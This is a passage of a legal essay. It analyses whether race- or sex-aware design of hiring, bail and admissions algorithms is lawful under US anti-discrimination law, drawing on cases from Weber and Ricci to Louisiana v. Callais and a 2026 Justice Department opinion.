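Congress has dealt with one trait-aware practice directly. In the 1980s, state employment offices gave job seekers a federal aptitude test, and many offices converted each raw score into a percentile within the applicant's own racial group before referring anyone to an employer. Suppose a raw score of 300 is higher than 70% of scores in group B and 45% of scores in group A. The employer would then see a 70 for a group B applicant who scored 300 and a 45 for a group A applicant with the same raw score. A National Academies committee reviewed the system and in 1989 recommended, partly for technical reasons and partly for reasons of social policy, that offices keep using some form of score adjustment, possibly this one.

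Two years later Congress outlawed the practice. Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 applies to anyone who selects or refers job candidates. It forbids them to adjust the scores of "employment related tests", use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

This ban is probably the best single piece of evidence for the strict view. It has no exception for adjustments that help a disadvantaged group or make a test more accurate, although an expert committee had favoured adjustment partly on technical grounds. Congress put the ban in the same statute that wrote disparate impact into Title VII, so it made employers answer for unequal results while prohibiting one obvious way to even them out.

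The ban's scope is less clear. Wisconsin's expanded certification procedure added candidates from under-represented groups to the lists from which state agencies hired. To decide whether the ban prohibited this, the Wisconsin Attorney General (1992) had to interpret words such as "referral", "adjust" and "employment related tests". The same words matter for algorithms, because a scored online quiz is an employment related test on any reading, but a model that ranks CVs may not be. The ban covers only employment, so it does not apply to a lender or a court that adjusts scores.

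### Ricci v. DeStefano

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned promotion exams in the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of both Black and Hispanic candidates, a ratio of 0.59. The city did not adjust anyone's score, but it feared a disparate impact suit, so it threw out the results and promoted nobody. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

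The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. The city had rejected the results because the higher scorers were white, and the majority treated this as disparate treatment unless the city had a valid defence. The city needed a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Wanting to comply with disparate impact law was not enough, and neither were unequal pass rates alone. The majority found no strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job, or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact. The Court added that if the city accepted the results and Black candidates sued, it could defend itself by showing that it would have lost a disparate treatment suit had it rejected them.

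In *Ricci*, New Haven applied the same cut-off to candidates of every race and discarded everyone's results. The majority still found intentional discrimination, because officials had acted on the racial breakdown of the results. *Ricci* therefore matters to engineers who never give a model anyone's race but do check its results by group. Justice Scalia wrote separately that disparate impact law places "a racial thumb on the scales", and that the Court would one day have to decide whether that law is constitutional.

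### Students for Fair Admissions and Ames

A "disparate benefit" to one group may disadvantage others. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which ended most consideration of race in college admissions, Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that places are limited, so an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for others. This is true of the college simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, where a larger Black share of a fixed class meant rejecting other students. It is less clearly true of bail, since a city does not have to fill a fixed number of jail cells.

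The decision also left governments with few ways to justify a racial classification. The Court counted only two interests that have ever been compelling enough: preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot, and remedying specific, identified discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute. Better prediction is not one of them. The justices also criticised racial categories such as "Asian" and "Hispanic" as arbitrary or overbroad, and a model that takes race as an input will usually have learned from records that use those categories.

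Harvard is private, and the case against it was brought under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers recipients of federal money. Courts read Title VI to forbid whatever the Constitution would forbid a government to do. They read Title VII, the employment statute, somewhat differently, but its wording is similar, and Justice Gorsuch argued in a concurrence that the two should mean the same thing.

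*Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) removed an obstacle to these claims. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said her employer had favoured gay colleagues over her. Several appeals courts, including the one that heard her case, had placed an extra burden on plaintiffs from majority groups. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that burden because Title VII gives every individual the same protection. The low-rated man at the sales company would therefore have to prove exactly what a woman would. But *Ames* did not concern affirmative action, so it does not settle whether an employer may ever favour a disadvantaged group.

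### Louisiana v. Callais

In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court decided whether a government may use race in drawing voting districts when a civil rights statute seems to require it, a question none of the cases above had decided. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act forbids electoral rules that give members of a racial group less opportunity than other voters to elect the candidates they prefer. Congress amended Section 2 in 1982 to refer to results, after critics complained that discriminatory intent was too hard to prove.

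Louisiana has six seats in the House of Representatives, and its 2022 map had one district with a Black majority. A federal judge held that the map probably violated Section 2 because it lacked a second. The state then drew a map with two, and the new district stretched some 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge. Other voters sued, claiming that the new map was racial discrimination. On 29 April 2026 the Court struck it down by six votes to three.

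Justice Alito, for the majority, accepted that compliance with Section 2 can justify the use of race, but he read the section narrowly. Section 2 enforces the Fifteenth Amendment, which bars only purposeful discrimination in voting. Alito reasoned that Congress cannot enforce the amendment by banning disparate impact alone, so a state is liable only when the circumstances support a "strong inference" of intentional discrimination. The plaintiffs who challenged the 2022 map had not shown this, partly because their own maps did not protect the Republican incumbents the state wanted to keep. Section 2 had therefore never required a second district and could not justify using race to create one. Justice Kagan replied in dissent that the majority had turned an effects test into a purpose test, against Congress's instructions.

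Parts of this reasoning could apply to algorithms. Alito wrote that outside districting, almost any use of race in a government's decision triggers strict scrutiny. A city that uses a model with race as an input would be using race in its decision, even if race had little weight. He also described mapmaking as an algorithm whose parameters the legislature chooses, and held that minority voters are entitled only to the opportunity that results from the state's permissible criteria. An employer could similarly argue that applicants are entitled only to the opportunity that results from a hiring model with neutral inputs.

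The rule on alternative maps could also affect cases about algorithms. Plaintiffs in districting cases offer maps that would serve the state's aims with more racial balance, much as a plaintiff in an employment case looks for a less discriminatory alternative. The Supreme Court held that such a map must meet the state's legitimate goals "just as well", and that it has no value as evidence if the plaintiffs used race to draw it. By analogy, a model trained with a penalty for gaps between groups would have no value as evidence either. A plaintiff who trained thousands of models without race, and then pointed to the one with the smallest gap, might still have a case.

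*Callais* is hard to extend in this way because Alito's argument about what Congress may ban depends on the Fifteenth Amendment. Congress applied Title VII to private employers under its power over interstate commerce, which is not limited to purposeful discrimination. To cut back disparate impact law in private employment, a court would need a different argument, such as that the statute pushes employers to discriminate.

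Five weeks after *Callais*, in *Allen v. Milligan* (2026), the Supreme Court let Alabama use a congressional map that a lower court had blocked. The unsigned order says that *Callais* had resolved the tension between claims about diluted votes and "our colorblind Constitution". Banks, Charles and colleagues note in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (2026) that a majority had never before used that phrase approvingly. The order is only an emergency stay, three justices dissented, and its reasoning does not depend on the phrase, but government lawyers quoted the phrase a week later.

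### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

Those lawyers work in the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law. In February Andrea Lucas, the chair of the EEOC, asked them whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions are constitutional as her agency interprets and applies them. T. Elliot Gaiser, who heads the office, replied on 9 June in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they are not.

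Gaiser starts from the premise that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group. An employer who can be liable for that impact alone will watch the racial results of his decisions and change the decisions to avoid being sued, as New Haven did. Gaiser regards such changes as racial discrimination, even if the new rule is neutral on its face. The Constitution bars the government from discriminating by race, and he argues that the government may not get around this bar by pressing employers to discriminate.

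Gaiser thinks disparate impact law can stand if it is read purely as a way to detect hidden intent, since courts try to read statutes in a way that keeps them constitutional. On his reading, an employer has to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, SAT scores and high school diplomas are presumptively job-related. The plaintiff must prove that the particular practice caused the disparity and offer an alternative that is equally effective, taking cost into account. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

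This is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the employer lost even though the Court accepted that the company had not meant to discriminate. Gaiser answers that the company's history made that finding doubtful. That is a fair point about the facts, but the justices did not rely on it. They wrote that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices and "not simply the motivation". Twenty years later, Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute without adding an intent requirement. Gaiser's claim about pressure also needs evidence of how often employers respond by discriminating. His main example is *Ricci*, where existing law already protected the firefighters who lost out.

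The opinion binds only the EEOC, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green explains in *The Death of Disparate Impact*. It does not amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). An employer who relies on it can still lose a lawsuit brought by a rejected applicant. Former EEOC leaders have called it a risk to employers, as the law firm Husch Blackwell reports in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

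Gaiser does not mention algorithms, but his reading would protect most trait-blind ones, because a model that predicts job performance is a reasonable way to choose staff. It would also take away an employer's best legal defence for making such a model fairer. *Ricci* permits race-conscious action if the employer has a strong basis for expecting disparate impact liability, and employers will rarely have that basis if they are rarely liable for predictive models. They also could not defend the change as a way to make the workforce more diverse. The Office of Legal Counsel rejects that defence, citing *Massey v. Borough of Bergenfield*, a 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court held that a preference for diversity is not a legitimate reason for an employment decision.

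### Which of the six uses the argument reaches

Separate cut-offs by group (use 6) are the easiest to challenge. The 1991 ban explicitly covers them in employment tests. Outside employment, a rejected applicant can point to someone from the other group who succeeded with the same score, and a public agency that set separate cut-offs by race would have to satisfy strict scrutiny.

Using the trait as an input (use 5) is nearly as open to challenge, because it can select the same people as separate cut-offs. If the law banned only the cut-offs, employers could escape the ban by moving the adjustment inside the model. An employer might have a good defense to the 1991 ban, since the screener gives each person only one score and nobody adjusts it, but that defense does not answer the general rule against treating individuals differently because of race or sex. A flat prohibition is also easier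 to apply than a rule that permits genuine corrections, because no judge has to decide which corrections are genuine.

When the trait enters only in training (use 4), the finished screener does not use it, so the displaced applicant has to rely on the engineers' purpose. A penalty for gaps between groups seems to meet the *Feeney* test, since the engineers adopt it because of its effect on the groups. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and treats any neutral action as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. It relies partly on Justice Alito's 2024 dissent from the Court's decision not to hear a case about admissions to a selective public high school in Virginia. Banks and colleagues point out that the Court has not adopted his position.

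Choosing between models by their group results (use 3) is closer to what happened in New Haven. Banks and colleagues imagine an employer who tests a screening model and finds that it selects white applicants at a much higher rate than Black applicants. The employer then retrains it on reweighted data, or switches to a model with a smaller gap and somewhat lower accuracy. Banks and colleagues think a court following *Ricci* could find either step discriminatory.

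Much depends on when the employer makes the change. Suppose the company with 1,000 applicants has told 180 people from group A that they have jobs. If it then switches to its second formula because of the group figures, only 162 people from group A will get jobs, and those who lose theirs are in much the same position as the firefighters. If its engineers instead compare the two formulas on old records before anyone applies, nobody has earned a job under the first. *Ricci* supports this distinction. Justice Kennedy wrote that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. He objected to throwing out results after candidates had relied on the process.

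The company's two formulas had the same error on the hold-out set, so the second is a less discriminatory alternative, and a company that refused to use it could face a disparate impact claim. New Haven, by contrast, had no strong evidence of such an alternative. An employer who gives up accuracy to narrow the gap, as in the example from Banks and colleagues, has a weaker justification. A supporter of the ban could still object that when two formulas predict equally well, race is the only reason left for choosing one of them. The Court in *Ricci* declined to decide whether a strong basis in evidence would satisfy the Constitution, which matters if the employer is a city.

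The argument is weaker against choosing the target with group effects in mind (use 2). The company that discovered its managers' bias in assigning sales territories had a race-neutral reason to change the target, because raw sales partly measured the territory rather than the salesperson. Measuring results by group (use 1) does not change how anyone is treated. Gaiser complains that the EEOC's guidelines bring race into the evaluation of nearly every employment practice, because employers have to study their results to know whether the guidelines apply. But he also accepts statistics as evidence of intent, and producing those statistics requires measuring results by group.

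### The reply that the cases need not extend so far

Banks and colleagues consider the spread of this reasoning dangerous. In their view, the Equal Protection Clause need not, and should not, stop institutions from finding and reducing racial inequality. *Callais* does not by its terms alter Title VII or the Fair Housing Act, and the Office of Legal Counsel cannot override *Griggs* or the 1991 statute. They add that a court might read *Ricci* narrowly, as a case about a test people had already taken. Many candidates had prepared for months for the exam, and New Haven announced only afterward that it would discard the scores. An employer who replaces a model before using it has not disappointed anyone in that way.

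They also object that a strict colorblind rule would allow large racial disparities but forbid efforts to reduce them. A model can produce such disparities, even through inputs that stand in for race, without anyone considering race, but a person who notices the disparities and tries to reduce them does consider it. Defenders of the rule who hold the anticlassification account can accept this description.

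Banks and colleagues argue briefly for a narrow reading and spend more of the essay explaining why the Court may not adopt it. They call Section 2 perhaps the clearest instruction Congress has ever given to pay attention to racial effects. If that instruction could not justify the use of race in Louisiana, they doubt that disparate impact provisions with weaker foundations could. But Louisiana used race to assign voters to districts, whereas an engineer who picks the fairer of two trait-blind formulas does not assign anyone to anything by race. Pauline Kim, whom they cite for the opposite reading, argues that removing bias from a model in a race-aware way is not racial classification.

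## The view that much trait-aware design is not disparate treatment at all

Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, agrees with the strict view that an employer may not base a decision about an applicant on race. But in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (Kim, 2022), she argues that designers who consider race before that decision, in order to build a fairer process, have usually not discriminated against anyone and so need no legal justification.

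A white applicant who sues under Title VII must first show that the employer treated him worse because of his race. The employer needs a defence, such as a lawful affirmative action plan, only if the applicant succeeds. That defence is hard to establish, so the order in which a court takes the two questions can decide the case. Kim thinks scholars who want to protect race-aware algorithms, such as Jason Bent, Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, concede too much by going straight to the defence.

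### Changing a process and deciding a case

Kim relies on cases such as *Duffy v. Wolle* (1997), in which an employer advertised a job nationally to attract a diverse pool of applicants and hired a woman. A man who had hoped for the job sued. The wider search had probably reduced his chances, but a federal appeals court held that having to compete with a larger pool of qualified people is not a harm the law recognises. There was no evidence that the employer had chosen among the applicants on anything but their qualifications. A federal court in Alabama reached a similar result under the Constitution in 2006, after a white prison officer complained that wide advertising had brought in more Black competitors.

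Recruitment is an easy case because a bigger pool doesn't change the standard for judging each person. Buffalo went further and replaced a promotion exam, partly in the hope of more racially balanced results. A white candidate whom the city then passed over sued, relying on *Ricci*, and lost on appeal in 2013. Kim reads *Ricci* narrowly, as protecting people who had relied on a test. She adds that the justices seemed to approve of New Haven's decision to consult extra minority firefighters when it designed the exam.

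*Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999) involved something closer to an algorithm. William Hayden and 67 other white, Latino and female applicants to a police department on Long Island challenged its entrance exam, which the county had designed to reduce the disadvantage to minority candidates. The exam had 25 sections, but the county counted only nine, according to *Reverse discrimination* (2010), a post on a blog about public personnel law. The appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit. Judge Keith accepted that the designers had race in mind, but noted that everyone took the same exam and the county scored every paper the same way.

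Counting nine of 25 sections is a crude way of choosing a model. The county considered the groups' results and gave some sections a weight of one and the rest a weight of zero, which is lawful under *Hayden* if the weights are the same for everybody. Gottfredson (1996), in *Racially Gerrymandering the Content of Police Tests*, objects that the county removed the exam's mental demands to satisfy the Justice Department and left it "nearly worthless". If she is right, the county narrowed the racial gap by making the exam worse. That is a serious objection to the policy, but it does not show that the county treated anyone differently because of race. A greater legal worry is that *Hayden* came ten years before *Ricci*, and a court today might ask whether candidates had relied on the sixteen sections that did not count.

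For public bodies, Kim distinguishes racial classification, which triggers strict scrutiny, from mere awareness of race. Texas, for example, guaranteed a university place to students in the top tenth of every high school in the state. The legislature wanted more Black and Hispanic students and knew that many schools were segregated, yet the Supreme Court showed no concern about the plan when it reviewed the university's admissions. Justice Kennedy wrote in 2007 that a school board may choose sites for new schools with a similar aim, since this does not sort individual pupils by race. But he wrote only for himself, and he has since left the Court. Kim also admits that the justices have never defined "racial classification".

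### How Kim's argument sorts the six uses

Measuring results by group (use 1) is plainly lawful on this view. Governments routinely collect racial data, and in *Morales v. Daley* (2000) a federal court in Texas upheld the census's questions about race without applying strict scrutiny.

Kim is almost as confident that choosing the target or the data with group effects in mind (use 2) is not disparate treatment. Suppose supervisors give Black employees lower ratings even though they are as productive as anyone else, and the designers remove the ratings from the data. White applicants may be worse off, but Kim says they had no right to a model that gave them an unfair advantage. Her example of changing the target is the health algorithm that used patients' costs as a proxy for illness. When researchers had it predict chronic conditions instead, it was still highly predictive and the racial gap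 shrank substantially.

Her argument for choosing between models by their group results (use 3) starts from the fact that many models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular people. Emily Black and Matt Fredrikson found that removing one person from the training data could change the outcome for somebody else, with up to 7% of the data affected. There is therefore no single correct model, and nobody is entitled to a place merely because one of the candidate models would have given them one. On this reasoning, the company with 1,000 applicants may pick whichever of its two equally accurate formulas has the smaller gap.

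Kim is less certain about using the trait only in training (use 4). In one hiring model, being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse were correlated with good job performance. A designer who notices that such inputs hurt Black applicants, and sees no good reason to keep them, may remove them. A program that automatically deletes inputs until the racial gap disappears is harder to defend. Kim suggests that designers are safer if they can give a reason for each change, such as unreliable data or past discrimination, and less safe if they seem to want proportional results for their own sake. Keeping race out of the finished screener does not guarantee that it is lawful. A designer who used racial data to find close proxies for a group, and then trained the model to exclude its members, would have discriminated intentionally.

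Her boldest claim is that an algorithm may sometimes use race as an input when deciding (use 5). She means cases where the same fact predicts different things for different groups, so that race changes the weight of another input instead of adding a fixed bonus. She cites Justice Powell's footnote in *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), which says that if a university considered race only to cure established inaccuracies in predicting grades, "it might be argued that there is no 'preference' at all". Powell's example closely resembles the college simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, but the footnote is only one justice's remark about a possible argument.

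Kim does not defend separate cut-offs (use 6) when their purpose is to produce proportional results. In hiring, they may fall under the 1991 ban on adjusting scores. Even where the ban does not apply, they too closely resemble the quotas that the Supreme Court has repeatedly condemned.

### What information means and what a person must achieve

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, defends use 5 at greater length. She confines her argument to race and the Constitution, and her main example is an algorithm that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend.

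Suppose a court calls white defendants high-risk if they score six or more and Black defendants high-risk if they score eight or more. Hellman agrees that these different thresholds would trigger strict scrutiny and probably fail it. She contrasts them with different "tracks". If unstable housing predicted reoffending among white defendants but not Black defendants, the model would count it only for white defendants. The threshold for high-risk would be the same for everyone. Race would only determine which facts are relevant, and the model would use only relevant facts on both tracks.

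Hellman bases the legal argument on two practices that courts have allowed. The first is the census question about race. The second comes from *Brown v. City of Oneonta* (2000), in which a crime victim in a New York town described her attacker as Black and the police looked for Black residents to question. The appeals court found no racial classification, because the police were following a description. Hellman infers that a use of race is disparate treatment only if it affects people directly and rests on a generalisation about a racial group. The Oneonta police relied on a generalisation about eyewitnesses, not about a racial group, and the two-track model similarly relies on one about housing.

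Hellman warns that the Supreme Court has not ruled on either practice, and that the doctrine may not be coherent enough to yield principles. The analogies are also strained. A person's census answer does not decide what happens to her, but a two-track model uses her race to calculate her score. In *Oneonta*, race described one suspect, while in a model it represents a pattern across thousands of people. *Callais* has since made it even harder for a public agency to argue that its use of race escapes strict scrutiny.

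The example of the biased managers is a good test of the argument, although it concerns sex and a private company. The model learns that a low rating predicts sales of 80 for a man but predicts nothing for a woman. This is a generalisation about the managers, much like one about eyewitnesses, so Hellman's reasoning would seem to allow it. But the model must also give each woman a score, and with no other information it gives her 100, the average for women. That is a generalisation about women, and it puts her ahead of the low-rated man. The argument works better if the company also has everyone's past sales, as in the original example. The model would then use a woman's sex as a reason to ignore her rating, and her own record would determine her score.

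Even with more data, the line is hard to find in a formula. Let *x* be a rating, let *r* be 1 for women and 0 for men, and suppose the model is

*y* = *a* + *bx* + *cr* + *dxr*.

Here *d* is the difference in what a rating point means for women and for men, which Hellman would allow. The term *c*, which looks like a plain generalisation about women, is only the gap between women and men whose rating is zero. If the company numbers its ratings from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4, *c* becomes *c* − *d*, although every prediction stays the same. This difficulty doesn't arise for a variable with a natural zero, such as the number of prior arrests. Ratings have no natural zero, so a judge could not tell from the formula how much of a woman's score comes from her being a woman.

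### Giving everyone the same value of the trait

Another approach uses the trait to train the model but keeps it out of the decision. The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed it in 2011, and Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, apply it to bail. The designer first fits

*y* = *a* + *bx* + *cr*

to past cases, where *r* is the protected trait. When new people arrive, she keeps *a*, *b* and *c* but gives everyone the same value of *r*, such as the average. Yang and Dobbie call this "colorblinding-inputs". They also offer a "minorities-as-whites" version, which learns the weights from white defendants alone and applies them to everybody.

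The purpose is to stop other inputs from standing in for race. Suppose there are 100 defendants in each of two groups, and 30 people in group A and 70 in group B have a prior arrest. The chance of missing court, in per cent, is 10 + 20*x* + 10*r*, where *x* is 1 for anyone with a prior arrest and *r* is 1 for anyone in group B. A trait-blind model scores people without an arrest at 13 and people with one at 37, so it adds 24 points for an arrest, although the arrest itself is worth 20. The extra four points, 10 × (0.7 − 0.3), appear because people with an arrest are more likely to belong to group B. If the designer fits the full formula and then sets *r* to 0.5 for everyone, the scores are 15 and 35, and an arrest adds 20 points.

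| Model | Score with no prior arrest | Score with a prior arrest | Gap between the groups' average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses *r* when scoring | 10 (A), 20 (B) | 30 (A), 40 (B) | 18 |
| Never receives *r* | 13 | 37 | 9.6 |
| Fits *r*, then sets it to 0.5 | 15 | 35 | 8 |

A judge who jailed everyone with a score above 36 would jail people with prior arrests under the blind model and release them under the compromise. The remaining gap of 8 comes entirely from the difference in arrest records. The method treats those records as accurate, so it does not correct for biased policing. It also loses some accuracy, because 37% of people with a prior arrest miss court and a score of 35 is therefore too low for them on average.

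Yang and Dobbie tested both versions on data from New York City's pretrial system. Each version substantially reduced the number of Black defendants in detention compared with commonly used algorithms. They argue that the method respects equal protection because nobody's treatment depends on race. Deleting every input correlated with race would leave almost nothing to predict with. The method is a form of use 4, and it is easier to defend than a penalty for gaps between groups because the designer does not aim at any particular racial result. The same correction could lower a disadvantaged group's scores if its members did better than their other characteristics suggested.

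That is why it cannot help the women with biased ratings. Let *x* be 1 for a high rating and *r* be 1 for a woman. The fitted formula is 80 + 40*x* + 20*r*, which correctly predicts 80 for low-rated men, 100 for women and 120 for high-rated men. If the company sets *r* to 0.5 for everyone, the women and the low-rated men all score 90, so it has to draw lots among them again, as with the blind model. Learning the weights from men alone produces the same tie, at 80.

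Suppose instead that the managers rate half of the women high and half low at random. A high rating then predicts 40 in extra sales for a man and none for a woman, but the formula has only one weight for both. That weight comes out at 20, which is too low for men and too high for women. To do better, the model needs the employee's sex as an input, which the compromise removes.

### When a model infers the trait

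A screening algorithm that never receives anyone's race may still be able to infer it from other inputs. Kim cites a warning by Zachary Lipton and colleagues that a powerful model trained with a penalty for gaps between groups may, in effect, treat the groups differently.

Suppose an applicant's neighbourhood and school imply a 90% chance that she belongs to group B, and the designers penalise the model for a six-point gap between the groups. The model can close much of the gap by adding six points times each person's probability of belonging to group B. This applicant gets 5.4 extra points, and someone with a 10% probability gets 0.6. Two people with the same file still get the same score, so this looks like use 4, but its effect approximates that of separate cut-offs. The adjustment is also imprecise, because a group A applicant from a mostly group B neighbourhood gets nearly the full bonus,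 while a group B applicant from elsewhere gets very little.

Critics can argue that a court should therefore treat such training as harshly as open use of the trait. Supporters can answer that if the law allows the less accurate version, it has little reason to forbid a more accurate one. Kim partly agrees with both arguments, since she thinks the stage at which race is used should not by itself decide the legal question.

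Pope and Sydnor's method also works less well when the model is a large network. A simple regression that includes *r* can separate the effect of the group from the effect of the neighbourhood. But if a network can infer *r* from its other inputs, it may hardly use the *r* column, and fixing that column's value then changes very little.

### Whether the trait caused the outcome

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that the test for causation under Title VII is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." Anyone with access to an algorithm can run this test on it in seconds.

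In a version of the housing example with invented numbers, white defendants have a predicted risk of 20 if their housing is stable and 40 if it is not, while Black defendants have a risk of 30 either way. If the court jails anyone above 35, a white defendant with unstable housing goes to jail, and changing his recorded race to Black would keep him out of jail. *Bostock* is an employment case, but an employer who used race in the same way would face the same test.

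Kim thinks this is the wrong comparison. An algorithm has no agency, so a court should consider what would have happened if its designers had not taken race into account. They might have used different data or a different kind of model, and many people's results would have changed for reasons unrelated to race. A rejected applicant can show at most that his odds fell, which in *Duffy* was not a legal harm. Kim adds that the effects need not always favor the same group. In the housing example, a Black defendant with stable housing scores ten points higher than a white one.

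This reply is persuasive where the finished screener has no race column to change, as when a company chooses between two trait-blind formulas. It is weaker for use 5, because if a company already had a blind model and then added race, the blind model's results are an obvious baseline. None of the men with low ratings can prove that he would have won the lottery under the blind model, which supports Kim. But each of them went from a one-in-three chance to none, and no man's chances improved. They could also rely on the 1991 clause under which sex need only be a motivating factor. Kim observes that this clause has not changed how courts treat affirmative action plans, but a model with a column for sex is much more direct evidence than a general plan.

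### The dispute over Thomas Jefferson High School

A rule that treats identical files the same way can still be unlawful if the people who chose it meant to harm a racial group. Parents made that claim about Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology, a selective public school in northern Virginia. Alito (2024), in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*, describes the case in detail, but he writes as a critic of the school board.

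The school used to choose pupils largely by standardised tests, and 73% of the class that entered in 2020 was Asian American. Officials complained that the school did not reflect the racial makeup of the district. In December 2020 the board dropped the tests and reserved about 450 of the 550 places for middle schools, giving each one places equal to 1.5% of its eighth grade. Any applicant could compete for the other 100, with credit for factors such as poverty or still learning English. The Asian American share of offers fell from between 65% and 75% in earlier years to 54%. The Black share rose from under 3% to 7.9%, and the Hispanic share from 3.3% to 11.3%.

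A federal judge ruled for the parents in 2022, citing emails between officials as evidence that the board wanted to change the racial balance to the detriment of Asian Americans. In the Fourth Circuit's *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), two of the three appeal judges disagreed, holding that the policy had no disparate impact on Asian American applicants and that the board had no invidious intent. Asian Americans were slightly under half of the applicants, according to JD Supra's *The Race to Diversity in School*, so their share of offers was still larger than their share of applicants.

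Virginia and 20 Other States (2023) urged the Supreme Court to take the case, quoting its warning in *Students for Fair Admissions* that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly." In February 2024 the Court declined, which left the ruling in place but did not endorse it. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, dissented because he thought the appeal judges should have compared Asian American applicants' chances before and after the change. He imagined a school where 15% of pupils and ten of the twelve basketball players are Black, and a coach who uses a neutral-looking rule to drop five of the ten. Black pupils would still hold 42% of the team's places, so under the Fourth Circuit's reasoning they would have no claim.

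The example shows a flaw in the appeal judges' arithmetic, but Kim's argument does not depend on it. She would also condemn the coach, who removes known players because they are Black. The harder question for her is whether wanting to include more of one group also means wanting to exclude another when places are limited.

The same disagreement would matter if the company choosing between two formulas replaced the first with the second. Group A's selection rate would fall from 30% to 27%, while group B's would rise from 18% to 22.5%. By the Fourth Circuit's measure, group A would have suffered no disparate impact because its rate would still be higher than group B's. Alito's measure would treat the change as bearing more heavily on group A, and the engineers' own notes might be the proof of purpose. But his comparison requires an earlier policy, and a company that tests both formulas before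 using either has no earlier selection rate to compare.

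## The view that it is affirmative action and must be justified as such

Kim's approach works only if courts agree that a designer can take race into account without discriminating. Other scholars look for a legal justification for fairness corrections in case courts disagree. They treat most of these corrections as affirmative action, meaning measures that consider race or sex to help a group that discrimination has held back.

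Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, imagines a city that promotes firefighters to captain based on a written exam and a field test, weighted equally. The city learns that the exam predicts success well for white candidates but not for others, while the field test predicts it well for others but not for white candidates. It wants the exam to count for 75% of a white candidate's score and 25% of anyone else's. A candidate with 90 on the exam and 60 on the field test would then score 82.5 if he is white and 67.5 if he is not. The 1991 ban on adjusting scores forbids this, even if the city has a good business reason or a valid affirmative action plan. But a machine-learning model that receives each candidate's race could find similar weights on its own, and Bent argues that the law should allow this.

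Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, are more pessimistic about how courts will see such a model. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan admissions system that gave minority applicants 20 points on a 150-point scale. Ho and Xiang think the usual fairness corrections are very similar to this. Making race only one of hundreds of inputs may not protect a model, because Michigan also counted grades, test scores, essays and many other factors, and still lost. Using race only in training seems safer, but the finished model then cannot account for facts that mean different things for different groups.

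### The defence for employers

The main justification for employers comes from two Supreme Court decisions on Title VII. *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) concerned a Kaiser Aluminum plant in Louisiana, where about 39% of the local workforce was Black but fewer than 2% of the plant's skilled craft workers were. The company and the union set up a training program and reserved half the places for Black employees until the two percentages roughly matched. Brian Weber, a white employee, was turned down while Black colleagues with less seniority were admitted. The Court upheld the plan, reasoning that Congress had passed Title VII to open such jobs to Black workers and could not have meant to forbid a voluntary plan with the same aim.

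In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), a county agency in California had no women in its 238 skilled craft jobs. Paul Johnson scored 75 in an interview for road dispatcher, and Diane Joyce scored 73. The agency promoted Joyce, counting her sex as one factor, and the Court upheld that promotion too.

Under these cases, a plan must respond to a "manifest imbalance" in a job that one group has traditionally dominated. If the job needs special skills, the imbalance is measured against the people who have those skills. The plan must also be temporary and must not "unnecessarily trammel" the interests of everyone else, for example by firing them or shutting them out completely. The employer does not have to admit that it ever discriminated, and the plaintiff has to prove that the plan is invalid.

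Suppose group B makes up 40% of the qualified salespeople in a region but only 12% of a company's sales staff, and the company has long excluded the group. The company could argue that a screener that adds six points to group B's scores is a lawful affirmative action plan under *Weber*. It would need to say when the adjustment will end, because the model will keep adding the points until somebody changes it.

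The affirmative action defence suits a preference for a group better than it suits the correction of a biased prediction. Under *Weber* and *Johnson*, the defence depends on whether a group is under-represented, not on whether a prediction is wrong. If women already hold half of a company's sales jobs, there is no imbalance, so the company cannot rely on either case to justify giving its model each person's sex to correct biased ratings, however accurate the correction is.

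The 1991 ban is another obstacle, but Bent concludes that algorithmic corrections should survive it. Courts have let employers set different standards for men and women in physical tests, such as 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women, when both standards demand the same effort. But one of those courts relied on physiological differences between the sexes, and that reasoning does not support weighting test scores differently by race.

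### The defence for governments

Johnson's employer was a public agency, but he did not raise a constitutional claim. When a plaintiff does, a racial preference has to pass strict scrutiny, and an imbalance in the workforce is not enough to justify it. The main case is *City of Richmond v. J. A. Croson Co.* (1989). Richmond, Virginia, required its main building contractors to subcontract at least 30% of the value of each contract to minority-owned firms. Half of the city's residents were Black, but minority-owned firms had received less than 1% of its main construction contracts.

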